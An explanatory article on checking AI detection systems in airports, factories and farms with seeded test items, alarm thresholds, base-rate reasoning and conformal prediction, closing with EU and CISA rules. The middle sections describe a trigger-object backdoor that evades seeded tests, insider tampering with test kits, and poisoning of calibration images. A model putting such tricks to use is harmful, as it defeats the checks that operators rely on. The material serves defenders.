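Airports use covert tests and inserted images. In a covert test, an inspector posing as a traveller carries a harmless copy of a prohibited item through the checkpoint without the staff's knowledge. This tests everything from the X-ray beam to the hand search, but it takes people and time, so an airport can't do it often. Inserted images require less of both. The scanner maker Gilardoni told Bahic that its Threat Image Projection software inserts simulated threats into live screening sessions, which tests officers continuously without stopping the lane.

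An inserted image has never been through the scanner, so a knife in it still looks clear if the X-ray source has weakened or somebody is falsifying the detector's readings. The image tests both the detection model and the officer if the software adds it before the model runs, but only the officer if the software adds it on the officer's screen. In an alarm-only lane, even a perfect score on the officer-only test would give no information about the bags that the model clears.

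A factory can run reference parts down the line, some sound and some with defects that staff have already measured. Staff should check that the machine actually removes the defective parts, and they have to collect them all afterwards so that none reaches a customer. Handling scratches the parts, so an old reference part may be easier to detect than it was when new.

Farms can check a camera with a calibration panel, a board that reflects a known share of the light. If a panel that reflects 50% appears in the data as 40%, the camera or the light has changed. The panel tests the sensor but not the model that identifies weeds. To test the whole system, someone has to count weeds and crop plants in a few marked plots before the sprayer passes, then return days later to see which ones died.

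| Test | Sensor | Model | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert test at a checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image inserted before the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Image inserted on the officer's screen | No | No | Yes |
| Reference part on a conveyor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration panel | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-checked plot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a factory, the test result depends on which defects are used. Baitieva and colleagues point out that most recent inspection datasets contain only four or five types of defect, far fewer than a production line may have. At the 2% miss rate they use for comparisons, a detector called RD4AD passed 67.4% of the good parts in VisA, which has defects made in a laboratory, but only 20.1% in VAD, which has defects from production. The detector passed 67.7% of the good parts in BTAD, another set with real defects, so real defects aren't always harder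 to find. But a few parts scratched in the workshop may not represent what goes wrong on the line. A better test kit would consist of parts the factory has rejected, with as many types of defect as possible.

### How many misses should raise an alarm

Suppose a system normally misses 5% of seeded items. In a batch of 60 it will miss three on average, but sometimes five or six by chance. If the operator sets the alarm at seven misses, the chance of an alarm is

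P = 1 − Σ C(60, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the true miss rate, the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 6, and C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the system misses. A sound system with p = 0.05 sets off the alarm about 3% of the time. A system that has come to miss 20% sets it off about 97% of the time.

| True miss rate | Chance of an alarm: 60 items, alarm at 7 misses | Chance of an alarm: 240 items, alarm at 19 misses |
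|---|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 39% | 88% |
| 20% | 97% | over 99.9% |

If the miss rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a batch of 240 known samples will usually reveal it, but a batch of 60 usually won't. Testing 240 samples at one a day takes eight months, and an attack could be over by then.

The operator also has to know the normal miss rate fairly precisely. If the operator assumes 5% but the real rate is 7%, a system that is working normally will set off the alarm about 12% of the time, and staff may stop taking it seriously. Three misses in a trial of 60 items are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. With 30 misses in 600 items, the range narrows to between about 3.4% and 7.1%.

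These calculations assume that the items are independent. A factory that runs the same three cracked castings past the camera 20 times has 60 results, but a model tends to give the same answer for the same part each time, so the results mostly show how it handles those three castings rather than cracks in general.

### Attacks that depend on one object

Seeded tests are good at finding tampering that affects many items. If somebody corrupts a baggage model so that it misses every knife, and 12 of the 60 test items are knives, the model will miss at least 12 items and set off the alarm.

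Now suppose a backdoor makes the model miss a knife only when a particular object lies beside it. If none of the test bags contains that object, the system still misses about three items in 60, and the chance of an alarm stays at 3%. Testing 6,000 such bags wouldn't help either. Even if one test bag in 1,000 contained something that triggered the attack, a batch of 60 would include such a bag only 6% of the time, and that bag would add at most one miss.

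The official evaluations of the Rapiscan scanner had the same limitation, because they didn't include anyone trying to beat the machine. Operators can partly make up for this with a separate exercise in which a team tries to defeat the system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommend regular exercises of this kind in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), their guidance on AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Operators should also change the items in a test kit often and tell few people what it contains. Otherwise, an insider could tamper with the system so that it still passes the test.

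### One manipulated bag in a million

A detector that examines every bag for signs of manipulation might catch an attack that depends on one object, but such attacks are so rare that nearly all its alarms would be false. Suppose that one bag in a million is manipulated, and that the detector catches 90% of manipulated bags and has a false alarm rate of 1%. For every million bags, the expected numbers are

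true alarms = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false alarms = 999,999 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

That makes about 11,000 false alarms for each true one. Bahic reports that one of Smiths Detection's cabin-baggage scanners can process 850 to 900 trays an hour. If every tray counts as a bag, a single lane would have a false alarm about every seven minutes and a true one about every 1,300 hours. CISA advises operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, and warns that mistaken alarms distract staff and can lead to further errors.

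Whether the detector is still worth having depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm leads to an ordinary bag search, the airport searches about 1% of bags and finds up to 90% of the manipulated ones. Searching a random 1% would find only 1% of the manipulated bags, so the detector makes each search about 90 times as likely to find one. But if each alarm closes the lane and brings the police, no airport could accept 11,000 needless closures for each real attack.

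Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each has the same error rates and their errors are independent, they will both flag about 100 harmless bags in a million and 81% of manipulated ones. That is about 120 false alarms for each true one. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because whatever makes one detector flag a harmless bag may make the other flag it too.

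### A camera that is wrong in every frame

Tampering is much easier to detect when it affects every image. Suppose a factory's detector normally flags 10 frames in 1,000, all of them false alarms. Someone tampers with the camera, and the number rises to 50. The normal count has a standard deviation of about three, so 50 is nearly 13 standard deviations above average. The probability of reaching 50 by chance is less than one in a billion billion.

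Even a poor detector can reveal the problem if its flags are totalled over many frames. In this example it flags only 5% of the tampered frames, so its result for any single frame is nearly worthless. But a camera that takes one picture a second produces 1,000 frames in about 17 minutes.

Tampering could cause the increase, but so could a failing lamp or a batch of shinier metal. Reference parts can help narrow down the cause. If sound reference parts also produce more flags than usual, the fault is probably in the camera, the lighting or the path the data take. If they don't, the production parts have probably changed. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including their own senses. Here, that could simply mean picking up a flagged part and looking at it.

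Farms are harder to monitor this way because normal conditions differ so much between them. *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (Melki, Bombrun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one spraying system in which 43% of images led to spraying on one farm and 69% on another, with no attacker involved. A sudden change within one field would be more suspicious than a difference between two farms, but a patch of thick weeds could also cause such a change.

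### Choosing an error rate for a weed sprayer

Conformal prediction lets a developer choose how often a model may miss something. Melki and colleagues used it to guarantee that a sprayer would hit at least 90% of weeds. They had 510,600 images from 21 farms in France and other European countries, and agronomists had labelled each one as weed, background or one of four crops. Their ordinary neural network correctly labelled 82% of the weed images.

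The method leaves the network unchanged and adds a calibration step. A simple version with illustrative numbers works like this:

1. Set aside 999 labelled weed images that the network hasn't trained on.
2. Give each image the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to "weed". A high score means the image is unusual for a weed.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
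4. For each new image, keep "weed" as a possible label if its score is 0.85 or lower, which means the network gives "weed" a probability of at least 15%.
5. Spray if "weed" is a possible label, even if the network considers another label more likely.

If a new weed image comes from the same population as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the sprayer treats the weed. This holds however poor the network is, although a poor one will make the sprayer treat many more spots without weeds.

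Melki and colleagues used a more elaborate score that adds a penalty when the network ranks other labels above the one being scored. They calibrated and tested the system on 100 random splits of images from the same farms. Weeds appeared in 29% of the images.

| When the system sprays | Weeds sprayed | Images sprayed |
|---|---|---|
| "Weed" is a possible label | 90% | 40% |
| "Weed" is the most likely label | 76% | 32% |
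| "Weed" is the only possible label | 70% | 25% |

Only the first rule has the guarantee, and it still sprayed 60% less than treating the whole field would. But the rule does not limit crop damage. If the system lists both "corn" and "weed" as possible labels for a corn seedling, the seedling is sprayed.

The guarantee also depends on the new images coming from the same population as the calibration images. Melki and colleagues tested this by using the system on ten new farms without retraining or recalibrating it. It covered 90% of weeds on average, but coverage on individual farms ranged from 78% to 94%, and three farms fell short of the target. They fell short without any attack, because their plants and images differed from the ones used for calibration. On another farm the system sprayed 94% of the weeds, but it sprayed in response to 69% of all images when only 24% contained weeds.

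An attacker can deliberately make the new images different. In the example above, an attack that pushed the probability of "weed" below 15% in every weed image would stop the sprayer from treating any weeds, but the software's stated guarantee would still be 90%. Corrupting the calibration images could do similar damage. If someone replaced the difficult images with easy ones, the threshold would drop and the sprayer would miss more ordinary weeds.

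A grower can use hand-checked plots to test whether the guarantee holds in a particular field. A system that meets its 90% target should miss about six of 60 weeds. If the alarm goes off at 11 or more misses, such a system would trigger it about 3% of the time, while one that sprayed only 78% of weeds would trigger it about 80% of the time. Weeds chosen from all over the field provide more information than neighbouring weeds, which tend to be similar.

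### What the law and official guidance require

The EU AI Act's main rule on data integrity, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The systems' instructions must also state their accuracy, which could give buyers a baseline for seeded tests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I. It also moved machinery out of their direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. AI used solely for quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count as a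 safety component, so many inspection cameras may fall outside the high-risk rules. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires manufacturers to design machines so that external radiation doesn't interfere with their operation. This could cover a laser or radio signal aimed at a sensor, though the clause doesn't mention deliberate attacks. Voluntary guidance that CISA published with agencies from six other countries in December 2025 advises operators to include AI in a data integrity programme, log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and define a known good state so that they can tell when to restore a system from a backup.
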